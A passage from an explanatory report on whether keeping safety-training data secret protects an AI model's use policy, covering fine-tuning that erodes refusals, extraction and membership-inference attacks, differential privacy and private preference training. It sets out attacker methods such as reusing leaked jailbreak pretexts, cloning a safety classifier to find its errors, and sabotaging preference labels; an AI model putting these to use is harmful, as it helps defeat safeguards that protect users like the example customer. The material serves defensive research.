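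The researchers then trained four base models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The safety examples came from BeaverTails, a public dataset with 7,774 harmful prompts, which they paired with refusals. They trained some versions of each model on the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples most similar to the later task, and others on the least similar examples or a random selection of the same size. After the models were fine-tuned, a classifier judged their answers to a standard set of harmful requests. The harmfulness score is the share it judged unsafe.

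The table gives the scores with 5,000 safety examples and two harmless tasks, general instructions (Alpaca) and conversation summaries (SAMSum). Each cell lists the score for the most similar safety data, then the score for the least similar.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.0% / 6.7% | 44.7% / 39.7% | 39.0% / 35.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 16.7% / 10.3% | 52.8% / 48.7% | 80.3% / 70.0% |
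| Gemma-2-2B | 32.3% / 23.3% | 76.0% / 68.0% | 81.7% / 76.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15.7% / 10.3% | 65.7% / 62.3% | 64.7% / 58.3% |

The models with the most similar safety data ended up more harmful in every cell. The study also tested two small fine-tuning sets that especially damage refusals. With these included, the pattern held in 31 of 32 comparisons without an added defence, across all four tasks and both sizes of safety set. The abstract gives the largest difference as 10.33 percentage points, but the detailed results include one of 20 points, for Gemma-2-2B with 1,000 safety examples.

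It is less clear that similarity made the refusals wear off faster. For three of the four models, the version with the most similar data was already more harmful before fine-tuning. The increase in harmfulness from the starting score was larger with the most similar data in four of the table's eight comparisons, and larger with the least similar data in the other four. These increases are approximate because each starting score is an average over the safety sets chosen for all four tasks. Llama-2-7B gives the cleanest comparison because its versions started out almost equally safe, and their final scores differed by three to five points.

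The amount of safety data often mattered more than its similarity. Llama-2-7B reached only 32.3% after fine-tuning on Alpaca when its safety training used all of BeaverTails, compared with 39.7% when it used the 5,000 least similar examples. Deleting the similar examples to make refusals last could therefore weaken them.

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that developers should keep safety-training data confidential, because an attacker who had that data could design fine-tuning data to resemble it. The worry is reasonable, but their experiment didn't test such an attack. The researchers varied the safety data while keeping each fine-tuning task fixed, whereas an attacker could change only the fine-tuning data. Changing the fine-tuning data may have a similar effect.

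They also suggest that companies offering fine-tuning compare each customer's data with the safety data behind several models, then either choose a model whose safety data are dissimilar to the customer's or refuse the job. This could create a side channel like the ones in filters. If the company's decision depends on secret safety data, a customer who submits many slightly different datasets might learn something about the safety data from the decisions.

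### Attackers who don't need the safety data

Even in the best case for Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning on the harmless Alpaca dataset raised the harmfulness score from about 7% to about 40%. When the safety data was more similar to Alpaca, the score rose another five points. An attacker who can fine-tune the model can therefore get most of the increase in harmfulness without knowing how the developer taught it to refuse.

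Other studies support this conclusion. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to damage the refusals of two model families. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that models can lose their safety training after learning to reason about harmless problems. If an ordinary customer can break the refusals by accident, a developer gains little by hiding the safety data from a determined attacker.

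Small amounts of safety data can also repair the damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ten safety examples reduced the success rate of harmful requests to zero after the 100-example fine-tuning, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. Fixed text at the start of the answer partly restored the refusals without any training. Since that text contained no new safety knowledge, the paper infers that fine-tuning hadn't erased what the model had learned about safety. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, just 50 examples of reasoning about safety brought the attack success rate back down, although the model still argued for complying in some of its reasoning.

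Hsiung and colleagues also found that mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data reduced harmfulness more than choosing dissimilar safety data beforehand. When safety examples made up 3% of the SAMSum data, Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score fell from 36–39% to 2–4%. People who fine-tune open models can use this defence only if they have suitable safety examples, which is an argument for publishing some.

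### Which safety data should stay secret

Besides the ease of fine-tuning, another argument against secrecy is that much of the material is already public. Anyone can download BeaverTails, Anthropic's harmlessness pairs and the weights of some safety classifiers, and providers publish use policies because customers need to know the rules. An attacker who wants typical forbidden requests with refusals can start from these sources. Cryptographers design ciphers to remain secure when the enemy knows everything except the key. By that standard, a policy defence is unsound if it fails once someone reads its training examples. Publishing the training data would also let outsiders find wrong labels and missing topics.

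This argument works well for ordinary refusals. If the insurer publishes a thousand invented requests for other people's medical records, each with a polite refusal, an attacker learns little that they couldn't learn by asking the assistant a few questions. The rule is public, so the assistant has to handle people who know it.

Even a policy defence that resisted every attack would give the insurer no reason to publish real conversations. It keeps Maria's messages secret to protect her, and removing her name may not protect her if a message describes an unusual illness or a family dispute that her former partner would recognise.

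Undisclosed boundary cases can give an attacker working attacks. Suppose the insurer's staff have collected twelve pretexts that fooled the assistant and labelled them for its next round of training. An attacker who obtains the list can use those pretexts until that training is finished. Afterwards the list is less useful, provided that the model has learned the general lesson and not just the twelve examples. Retraining and testing a model takes longer than replacing a stolen cipher key, so the insurer has good reason to keep the list secret in the meantime. The same applies to a safety classifier's known mistakes. With enough of the classifier's labelled borderline examples, an attacker might train an approximate copy and look for errors on it without sending the provider any suspicious requests.

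An attacker looking for an unknown weakness would need a method that finds rare examples without a starting guess, and neither extraction nor membership inference provides one. Barbero and colleagues found that extraction was more likely to recover examples that appeared in several versions or resembled text from earlier training, so a pretext that the insurer met only once is likely to be harder to extract. Membership inference on classifiers works best on borderline examples, but the attacker must already have an example to test it.

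### The experiment that would settle it

A brief literature search found no study that recovered safety-training data from a model, used the data against the same model's policy, and measured a fall in compliance with that policy. The link between recovering the data and defeating the policy must therefore be inferred from separate experiments, which used different models and mostly data that were already public.

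A developer could test how much an attacker gains by recovering safety data, using a model trained with safety data that nobody outside has seen. Four teams would try to weaken the model's refusals with the same budget and access. One would have no safety data, one a public set such as BeaverTails, one whatever it could recover from the model, and one the real data. If the team with the real data did no better than the team with the public set, keeping the data secret would do little to protect the use policy, though it might still protect Maria. If it did much better, the results of the team with recovered data would show how much of that advantage an outsider could get from the model alone.

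## What privacy protection does and does not do for the use policy

Keeping safety-training data secret is of little use if the model leaks it. Differential privacy (DP) is the only defence against such leaks that comes with a proof. It also helps enforce the use policy when a breach would mean repeating text that occurs once in the training data. But it does little to stop the model from revealing knowledge that many records share, and it can weaken the training that teaches a model where its use policy starts to apply.

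### How differentially private training works

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It changes ordinary training in two ways, which *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) describes as clipping each example's gradient and adding calibrated noise. One update has five steps:

1. Draw a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
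2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss for each record separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by replacing gᵢ with gᵢ × min(1, C / |gᵢ|).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add a random number to each entry of the sum, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC.
5. Divide by the batch size and move the weights a small step against the result.

Suppose a model has two weights, a batch has two records, and the clipping limit C is 1. Maria Keller's record has the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). Ben's gradient, (0.3, −0.4), has length 0.5 and stays as it is. The sum is (0.9, 0.4). If the noise is (−0.5, 0.2), the noisy sum is (0.4, 0.6), and dividing by two gives (0.2, 0.3). Clipping limits how much Maria's record can change the weights, and the noise hides a change of that size.

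Every update reveals a little more about the training data, so the developer uses privacy accounting to calculate the total ε from the sampling rate, the number of updates and σ.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, from scratch. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,000 updates with about 518,000 sequences per batch and σ of about 0.61, which gave a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. In any one direction, the noise in an update was about 0.61 times the largest push a single sequence could give. If 10,000 sequences pushed the same way, their combined push could be 10,000 times that maximum, while the noise stayed the same. This is why a model can learn grammar and common facts while learning almost nothing from any one sequence.

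### What the guarantee rules out

The bound on membership inference also works in reverse. An attack that succeeds at known rates shows that

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate).

The reported attack on distress classifiers found 19% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. If those rates are accurate, and ignoring δ, any valid guarantee for the attacked classifier must have an ε of at least ln(0.19 / 0.05), or about 1.3. If the developer had trained it with ε = 0.5, no attack could have found more than about 8% of members at the same false-positive rate. For the fully fine-tuned Llama-2 described earlier, where an attack found 98.1% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, the minimum ε is about 6.9.

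At VaultGemma's ε of 2, an attacker who accepts a 0.1% false-positive rate can identify at most about 0.74% of the training sequences. This limit is strong, but it applies to one sequence at a time.

### Knowledge that many records share

The guarantee for a group of records comes from applying the definition repeatedly. Removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Removing a second allows another factor of e^ε, so the limit for k records is e^(kε), and the allowance δ grows too. The factor of e^10, about 22,000, for Maria's ten conversations came from this calculation. To limit the factor to e for all ten, the developer would have to train with ε = 0.1.

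For forbidden knowledge found on a thousand web pages, the factor at ε = 1 is e^1000, which is too large to limit anything. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in the blog post announcing the model, also titled *VaultGemma*, acknowledge that the model can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain, but essentially cannot provide one that occurs in a single sequence. They also recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit where a developer can tell which records belong to whom. The insurer can do that for Maria's conversations, but nobody can do it for every page about a poison.

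Repeated documents weaken the guarantee in the same way. Google gave better sources more weight in VaultGemma's training mixture, so a document could appear up to seven times, although documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate record, so for seven copies of one sequence the factor is e^14, about 1.2 million.

Google's own test found no memorisation in its model trained with DP. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50, allowing for small differences. But this test rarely finds memorisation in models trained without DP either. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports rates below 0.1% for such models, so the improvement on this measure was less than 0.1 percentage points.

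*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, tests harder cases, using 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text, and always continue the same way there. Five copies at ε = 2 again give a factor of e^10, so the guarantee offers such passages almost no protection. The table shows how often each model reproduced the next 50 tokens of a passage exactly.

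| Model | Trained with DP? | One attempt | Best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | Yes | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No | 10.7% | Not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | No | 13.6% | Not reported |

Differential privacy seems to have reduced extraction of repeated text by roughly 30%. The comparison isn't exact, since Gemma 2 2B is larger than VaultGemma, Llama was trained on different data, and Diwan and colleagues couldn't check how often each passage occurred in Google's training set. They also asked VaultGemma for the contact details of people with common first names, and 2 of 200 answers matched real people, though they caution that this doesn't prove memorisation.

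### What DP does to rare lessons

The noise that hides Maria's record also hides other information that appears in only a few records. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, using invented facts such as the capitals of fictional countries. They trained GPT-2, a small older model, for 15 passes over data in which each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without noise, the model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none, although the most frequent facts had appeared a total of 900 times.

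Those thresholds won't hold for every model. VaultGemma learned many facts at ε = 2, with batches so large that the noise mattered much less. Its largest drop in score was still on the test that depends on particular facts. The table compares its scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, a newer model trained without DP, and of a GPT-2 model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
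| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a likely continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | Not reported |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now yields models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. Some of the gap between the private models and Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe.

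A privately trained model may also invent what it failed to learn. When Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though the articles used to check the claims were written after its training. An insurer's assistant that had learned little about Maria might make up a history of insurance claims for her. This would keep her real records private but could still harm her.

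Examples that teach the policy's boundaries are also rare. The insurer may have thousands of examples of ordinary questions and only a handful in which a caller pretends to be a customer's husband. Clipping is likely to affect that handful most, because an example the model gets badly wrong produces a large gradient. Suppose 99 ordinary examples each push the model towards answering with a strength of 0.1, and one example of the pretext pushes it towards refusing with a strength of 12. Without clipping, the model moves towards refusing, because 12 is more than the ordinary examples' combined 9.9. Clipping at C = 1 reduces the 12 to 1 and leaves the 9.9 unchanged, so the model moves towards answering.

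The definition of DP limits such lessons, whatever the training method. Suppose that 90% of training runs without the example produce a model that falls for the pretext. At ε = 1, at least 90% / e, or 33%, of runs with the example must also produce one (ignoring δ), so no single example can reliably teach a boundary. Ten examples could, because the divisor is then e^10, or about 22,000, which lowers the minimum to almost zero. At ε = 0.1, the minimum for ten examples is again 33%.

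The same limit protects the policy from sabotage. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) cites experiments by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples made attacks on a model succeed more than 90% of the time. If training without those ten examples produces an unsafe model 1% of the time, adding them can raise this to at most 2.7% at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1 there is no useful limit. *Antibody* (2026) gives some practical support for reducing the influence of harmful examples during fine-tuning. Models trained with its method kept their safety training and learned the customer's task better. But that method is designed to identify the harmful examples, whereas DP-SGD clips all examples by the same rule.

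The lost facts and lower test scores have been measured, but DP's effect on refusals is mostly a prediction. Apart from work on private preference training, a brief literature search found no study that tested refusals or resistance to jailbreaks in a model trained with DP, and the VaultGemma report includes no such test. A useful experiment would train two copies of a chatbot on the same safety data, one with DP and one without. It would compare them separately on common forbidden requests and on pretexts that have only a few training examples, because an average over all requests could hide a loss on the rare pretexts. In Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, privately fine-tuned models often predicted text better on average than ordinary ones, yet got more facts wrong.

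### Private fine-tuning leaves earlier knowledge in place

Training a large model from scratch with DP is expensive, so developers more often apply DP only to fine-tuning. In *LLM-PBE*, a toolkit for testing privacy, Li, Hong and colleagues (2024) call this promising when combined with methods that train only a small number of weights. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* reports a good balance of privacy and usefulness for full fine-tuning and LoRA, but a severe loss of usefulness for prefix-tuning, which trains only a set of added input values.

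Private fine-tuning would protect Maria's conversations with the insurer, but not anything the base model had already memorised. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. Private fine-tuning also leaves forbidden knowledge in the model. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they found no significant difference between private and ordinary fine-tuning in what it still knew from pretraining. A model that could explain a poison before private fine-tuning will therefore probably still explain it afterwards, unless the fine-tuning also teaches it to refuse.

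### What a model reveals about the whole dataset

DP also does little against property inference, as noted earlier. Hartmann and colleagues trace that leakage to three sources.

A model can leak information through the relationship it is supposed to learn. If a shop's model has learned that its customers buy surfboards in June, July and August, they probably live in the northern hemisphere. A safety classifier can leak in the same way. Suppose a message is equally common among people in distress and people who are merely annoyed. A well-trained classifier will give it a 10% probability of distress if a tenth of its training examples were labelled as distress, and 30% if three tenths were. Anyone who can read that probability learns the share of training examples labelled as distress. Better training makes this leak worse, since a perfect model reflects the relationship exactly.

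A model that is too simple for its task leaks in another way. Suppose the true rule is Y = X + 1, but the developer fits Y = βX, a line forced through zero. The best slope is

β = ΣXY / ΣX² = 1 + ΣX / ΣX².

If the training data have X = 1 and X = 2, the slope is 1 + 3/5 = 1.6. If they have X = 2 and X = 4, the slope is 1 + 6/20 = 1.3. The rule is the same in both cases, but the slope still reveals which values the developer trained on.

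The last source is the limited amount of data. Even if a model has the right form, its slope varies by chance, with a variance of about σ²/(ns²), where σ² is the variance of the errors in Y, n is the number of examples and s² is the variance of X. Doubling the spread of X cuts the slope's variance to a quarter, so a slope far from the true value suggests that the data were narrowly spread.

More data reduces the leak that comes from chance, and a better choice of model reduces the leak that comes from a wrong form, but both can increase the leak through the relationship between the features and the outcome. To reduce that last leak, Hartmann and colleagues suggest having the model use fewer features, ideally only those that cause the outcome. They tested this against an attacker who wants to know whether someone contributed data and who knows roughly what that person's records look like but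 has none of them. On synthetic data, training the model to keep only relationships that held across all contributors made this attack less successful.

The noise in DP training might blur small chance variations, but it can't be expected to hide the relationship itself. An insurer that considers such shares confidential would do better to balance its training set to a fixed, public ratio, then adjust the classifier's threshold without using the real share.

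### Deduplication, scrubbing and other measures without a guarantee

Deduplication reduces memorisation and also makes a DP guarantee more meaningful, because reducing seven copies of a text to one lowers the factor in the guarantee from e^14 to e^2. This holds only if the privacy accounting covers the deduplication step, which can itself leak information. Deduplication does much less for the use policy, because a thousand pages that explain a poison in different ways are not duplicates and so remain in the training data.

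Scrubbing finds personal details in the training text and deletes them or replaces them with placeholders. "Maria Keller had a knee operation on 4 March" becomes "[name] had a knee operation on [date]". A model can't reveal a name that was never in its training text, so scrubbing directly supports a rule against disclosing personal data. It is less useful when the rest of the text still identifies the person, and Ramesh and colleagues cite several studies for the view that simple anonymisation protects too little. A scrubber would also leave a poison recipe untouched, because the recipe contains no personal details, so the developer needs a separate filter for dangerous content. Google filtered VaultGemma's data for both, removing some unsafe text and some personal information before private training began.

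Training fewer weights, as LoRA does, can also reduce leakage, but not reliably. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) argues that LoRA protects sensitive data about as well as a privacy method should, without DP's extra computation. However, an attack on the LoRA-tuned Llama-2 found nearly half the members of one dataset. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) also found that LoRA reduced leakage, but the model learned more slowly and was less capable. Because LoRA freezes the original weights, any forbidden knowledge in them remains.

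*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more targeted method. It splits the sensitive data in half and trains a reference model on one half. While training the target model on the other half, it penalises any word to which the target gives a much higher probability than the reference does. If the target gives Maria's diagnosis a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.05, the difference in log-probability is ln 10, or about 2.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the penalty applies to the 1.8 above the threshold. Patterns that both models learn from their halves raise both probabilities equally, so they are not penalised.

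On student essays and clinical cases, this brought memorisation close to that of an untrained model with little loss of usefulness, while DP lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning. The method carries no guarantee against future attacks. It would also not suppress widely shared forbidden knowledge, since both halves contain it. If a pretext occurs in only one half of the safety data, the penalty would suppress what the model learns from it as if it were memorisation. The method therefore probably shares DP's weakness with rare policy examples, although Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test refusals.

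Another of their experiments suggests a way to reduce that conflict. They trained models to calculate a number from details in a job applicant's file, using rules of increasing difficulty. When a model could learn the rule, it memorised almost none of the numbers, as long as training stopped when performance on new files was best. When the rule was too hard, it memorised individual answers instead. If the same holds for safety labels, a policy that staff apply consistently should leave less to memorise than one full of unexplained exceptions. The insurer could write down why each borderline message counts as distress and relabel those that don't fit. Stopping training early would not be enough by itself, because it helped least with rare, unpredictable details, which include most secrets.

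### Where less memorisation helps the policy

For some rules, protecting the training data is nearly the same as enforcing the use policy. A rule against reproducing private records, passwords or copyrighted text is easier to enforce if the model never memorised that material, because a jailbreak that gets past the model's refusals still can't extract text that isn't stored in the weights.

DP's protection also survives later fine-tuning, whereas fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels brought back text that post-training had hidden. If a developer had pretrained a model with a small ε and Maria's note had appeared once in the training data, fine-tuning on other people's text could not make the model reveal more of the note than ε allows. The same applies to dangerous information that appears in only one place, such as a leaked description of an unpatched security flaw.

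DP helps least with widely repeated text, such as a bestseller that appears in many copies and quotations. The extraction results for VaultGemma suggest that DP reduces the recall of repeated text only moderately. Developers can also reduce memorisation without DP. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models trained without it that memorise much less than their predecessors, and the researchers saw no personal information in the outputs they classed as memorised.

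## Training for a use policy under a formal privacy guarantee

Differential privacy alone doesn't enforce a use policy, so a developer who wants both a formal privacy guarantee and a model that follows its policy has to achieve both in one training process. This is difficult because policy training often reuses the records that the guarantee is supposed to protect.

### The joint goal as a constrained problem

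Let T be the training procedure, D the protected records and θ the weights that T produces from them. The developer wants the lowest possible average task loss, subject to these conditions:

- Policy: the average, over forbidden requests x, of max_{a ∈ A} v(θ, a(x)) is at most τ.
- Privacy: T is (ε, δ)-differentially private for the protected records.

A is the set of disguises the model should withstand, and a(x) is the request x in disguise a. The value v is 1 if the model's answer breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and τ is the highest violation rate the developer will accept.

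Because of the maximum, a request counts as a failure if any disguise works. Suppose the insurer tries 50 disguises on each forbidden request, and each disguise has an independent 0.1% chance of success. At least one disguise will then work on about 5% of the requests, so the model exceeds a limit of τ = 1% even though only one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Testers can't try every disguise, so the rate they measure is a lower bound on the true failure rate.

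*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) already treats safety as a constraint. It analyses fine-tuning a model on a new task while limiting its loss on a set of safety examples, and also considers keeping the weights close to those of the original safe model. The joint goal is stricter because it requires the model to withstand the worst disguise of each request and adds the privacy condition.

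### Why the privacy condition can't go into the loss

A developer can turn the policy condition into a penalty by measuring violations on disguised requests and adding them, multiplied by a coefficient λ, to the task loss. If the model still breaks the policy too often, the developer raises λ. This works because violations depend on the model's final weights.

Differential privacy depends on how the developer arrived at those weights. Suppose the insurer trains a model without noise and gets the weights θ. Someone then writes a program that outputs θ whatever data it receives. That program has ε = 0 with respect to its input data, while the insurer's training run has no useful guarantee. Any penalty computed from θ alone would be the same for both. Differential privacy must also hold for datasets the insurer will never see, including ones with far stranger records than Maria Keller's. The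 developer therefore has to build privacy into the training procedure, as DP-SGD does.

The loss can include a penalty for a particular membership attack, because the developer can run that attack on the current weights. The combined loss is then

task loss + λ × policy violations + μ × the attack's success,

where μ is another weight that the developer chooses. The penalty that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues placed on words the target model predicts much better than a reference model is of this kind. Driving it to zero shows only that one attack has failed and puts no limit on ε. Teaching the model by example not to disclose identifiers, as Yang and colleagues do, gives no formal guarantee either.

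### How the stages share a privacy budget

The guarantee has to specify what counts as a protected record. For the insurer, it could be a conversation, everything one customer has written, a safety-training example or a single staff judgement. Customer conversations are the obvious choice, but Hsiung and colleagues argue that refusals last longer if attackers can't see the safety-training data, which is a reason to protect those examples too.

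Every training stage that uses a protected record uses part of that record's privacy budget. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applies the basic composition rule to preference training. If P stages each satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy on the same records, the whole process satisfies (Pε, Pδ)-differential privacy. Training with human feedback often has three stages, which are supervised fine-tuning on good answers, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. If each stage has ε = 2, the total ε is 6.

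That is much weaker than it may sound. If an attacker accepts a 0.1% false-positive rate, the cap on the share of members they can find rises from under 1% to about 40%. More refined accounting can give a total below 6, but each stage still adds to it.

Privacy losses don't accumulate across stages if each stage uses different records. The insurer could put a third of its customers into each stage, and the total for every record would stay at 2. It would have to divide the data by customer, because if Maria had conversations in all three parts, the total for her could reach 6 again. However, the model would learn from only a third of the data at each stage.

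Policy training on public data after private training uses none of the privacy budget, because the resulting model keeps the private model's guarantee. The insurer can therefore fine-tune privately on customer conversations and then teach refusals with public or invented requests for as long as it likes. This order also helps enforce the policy, since fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals and later safety training can restore them. But the guarantee holds only if the public or invented requests don't depend on the private data. If an employee reads Maria's conversation and bases a supposedly invented request on it, training on that request uses her record in a way that the privacy accounting doesn't include.

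Testing can also use up the privacy budget. Checking one finished model with public attack prompts uses none of it. But suppose the model fails, and the insurer retrains on the customer records, for five runs in total, and releases the best model. By the basic rule, five runs at ε = 2 add up to ε = 10, even though customers see only one model, because the choice of that model depended on all five. If the insurer instead kept the first private model and repeated only the policy training on public data, the total would stay at 2.

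### Attack prompts made from private records

Training a model to resist jailbreaks requires examples of disguised requests, which the insurer may want to make from real requests. Whether this is compatible with a privacy guarantee depends on how many private records go into each prompt.

If a disguised request comes from one record, the usual method still works. Suppose Maria's former partner once tried to get her claims history by posing as her doctor, and the insurer keeps that message as a protected record. The insurer can generate ten variants using only the message, public material and the current weights, which the noise in earlier updates already protects. It averages the loss over the variants, computes one gradient and clips it to the maximum length C. Removing the message still changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, so the noise still hides that change. If the insurer clipped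 each variant's gradient separately, removing the message could change the sum by up to 10C.

Some jailbreaks are a single piece of text that gets past the refusals on many requests. Suppose the insurer searches for one using a batch of 500 private requests, then attaches it to all of them. Removing one request could change the text the search finds, and therefore the gradients of the other 499. Each of those clipped gradients can change by up to 2C, and the removed request contributes up to C itself, so the sum could change by up to 999C. Noise designed to hide a change of C would give almost no protection.

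Deduplication caused the same difficulty, because one record affected how the system treated many others. The insurer could search for universal prompts using public requests, or run the search with differential privacy and add its privacy loss to the total. If it calculated a penalty using a reference model trained on private records, it would also have to train that model with differential privacy and count the privacy loss.

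### Randomised response on preference labels

Sometimes the prompts and answers are public and the only secret is which answer a person preferred. Protecting a single yes-or-no choice takes much less noise than protecting a whole conversation. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, use randomised response, a technique from the 1960s for asking embarrassing questions in surveys. Before training, each preference is reversed at random with probability

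q = 1 / (e^ε + 1).

The true label is then e^ε times as likely to appear as the false one, the largest ratio the definition allows. The table shows what this means for an attacker who initially considers the two preferences equally likely. The last column follows from the error bound of Zhou and colleagues, in which the error due to limited data grows by a factor of (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1).

| ε | Labels flipped | Most certain an attacker can be of one label | Labels needed for the same bound, relative to no flipping |
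|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 4.7 times as many |
| 2 | 11.9% | 88.1% | 1.7 times as many |
| 4 | 1.8% | 98.2% | 1.1 times as many |

At ε = 4 the developer loses almost no accuracy, but a person's label is close to public.

Training on flipped labels as if they were true makes the model too unsure of people's preferences. If 80% of raters prefer a refusal, flipping at ε = 1 reduces the reported share to about 64%. Because the developer knows q, they can recover the original share: (0.64 − 0.27) / (1 − 2 × 0.27) is about 0.8. They can correct the loss on each pair in the same way:

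corrected loss = [(1 − q) × loss with the reported label − q × loss with the opposite label] / (1 − 2q).

Suppose the loss is 0.40 with the true label and 1.11 with the false one, and ε = 1. If the label was kept, the corrected loss is 1.58 × 0.40 − 0.58 × 1.11, or about −0.01. If it was flipped, the corrected loss is 1.58 × 1.11 − 0.58 × 0.40, or about 1.52. Neither equals the true-label loss of 0.40, but their average does when weighted by the probabilities of keeping the label (73.1%) and flipping it (26.9%).

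The correction works on average, so it helps least where the policy depends on a few examples. If the insurer has only three labelled pairs for a pretext, the chance that at least two of the labels are wrong is about 18% at ε = 1 and about 4% at ε = 2. When that happens, the corrected loss will push the model the wrong way on that pretext.

The guarantee doesn't cover the text. If a prompt mentions Maria's knee operation, the model can memorise the prompt and both answers, and the guarantee still holds if an attacker extracts them. For many safety examples, the label is the least secret part, since anyone who has read the insurer's policy can guess that staff preferred the refusal. Label privacy is more useful for contested questions, such as political or religious ones, where a rater's choices may reveal their own views.

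### How label privacy helps a saboteur

A saboteur could submit false preferences to teach the assistant to disclose records. Zhou and colleagues analysed how this interacts with randomised response when the reward is a linear function of known features. They assume the saboteur can inspect the data and choose the labels of up to a fraction α of the pairs. The possible damage depends on whether the saboteur does this before or after the random flipping.

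The reason is the correction, which at ε = 1 turns a reported label of 1 into 1.58 and a reported 0 into −0.58. A saboteur who changes a label after the flip therefore shifts the value used in training by 2.16. One who changes it before the flip shifts the average value by only 1, because the flip sometimes undoes the change. At ε = 0.5 the later change has about 4 times the effect of the earlier one, and at ε = 0.1 about 20 times. The same factor appears in the paper's error bounds. Zhou and colleagues believe it is unavoidable when the data cover all the relevant features well, but suspect that a better analysis could reduce it in other cases.

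The insurer therefore has to choose who flips the labels. If each rater's device flips the label before sending it, the insurer never holds the true preferences, but a dishonest rater can skip the flip and send any label. If the insurer collects true labels and flips them itself, dishonest raters do less damage, but anyone who breaks into its database can read everyone's preferences.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the idea on GPT2-large, using 1,697 pairs of answers to questions about personal finance. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the pairs, and the "private" preference was always for the less risky option. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before preference training. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, averaged over five runs.

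| Setting | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected loss, 10% of labels sabotaged before flipping | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Corrected loss, 10% of labels sabotaged after flipping | 58.6% | 65.4% |

Without sabotage, the corrected loss won 65.8% of comparisons at ε = 0.5, against 60.4% for ordinary DPO on the same flipped labels. At ε = 0.1, it won 59.0% against 55.4%. These differences are all in the direction the theory predicts, but most are no larger than the variation between runs, which reached 5.6 percentage points.

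In this experiment, ε covered only the last stage of training. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model on only the answers that the true labels marked as preferred, so an attacker could look for traces of the preferences from that stage. They tested no harmful requests or jailbreaks, so the sabotage results show the effect of bad labels in general, not how far a saboteur could weaken a refusal.

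### PrivDPO

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents PrivDPO, a version of DPO with label privacy, tested on models with up to 32 billion parameters. PrivDPO protects only which of two answers a person preferred. It assumes that the attacker already knows the prompt and both answers.

For a given pair, the DPO gradient is −βψv. The vector v is the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability minus that of the rejected answer's, β is DPO's usual constant, and ψ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model still leans towards the rejected answer. Reversing the preference replaces ψ with ψ − 1 and leaves the line through v unchanged. All the information about the preference is therefore in one number, and PrivDPO randomises only that number. It replaces ψ with

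- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1/(e^ε + 1).

With ψ = 0.3 and ε = 1, these values are about 0.88, with probability 73.1%, and −1.28, with probability 26.9%. Their average is 0.3, so the update is right on average. If the person had preferred the other answer, the same two values would occur with their probabilities swapped. An attacker who sees one of them learns no more than ε allows.

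The main results come from Anthropic's public dataset of 161,000 helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. The table gives reward accuracy, the share of test pairs in which training raised the log-probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one.

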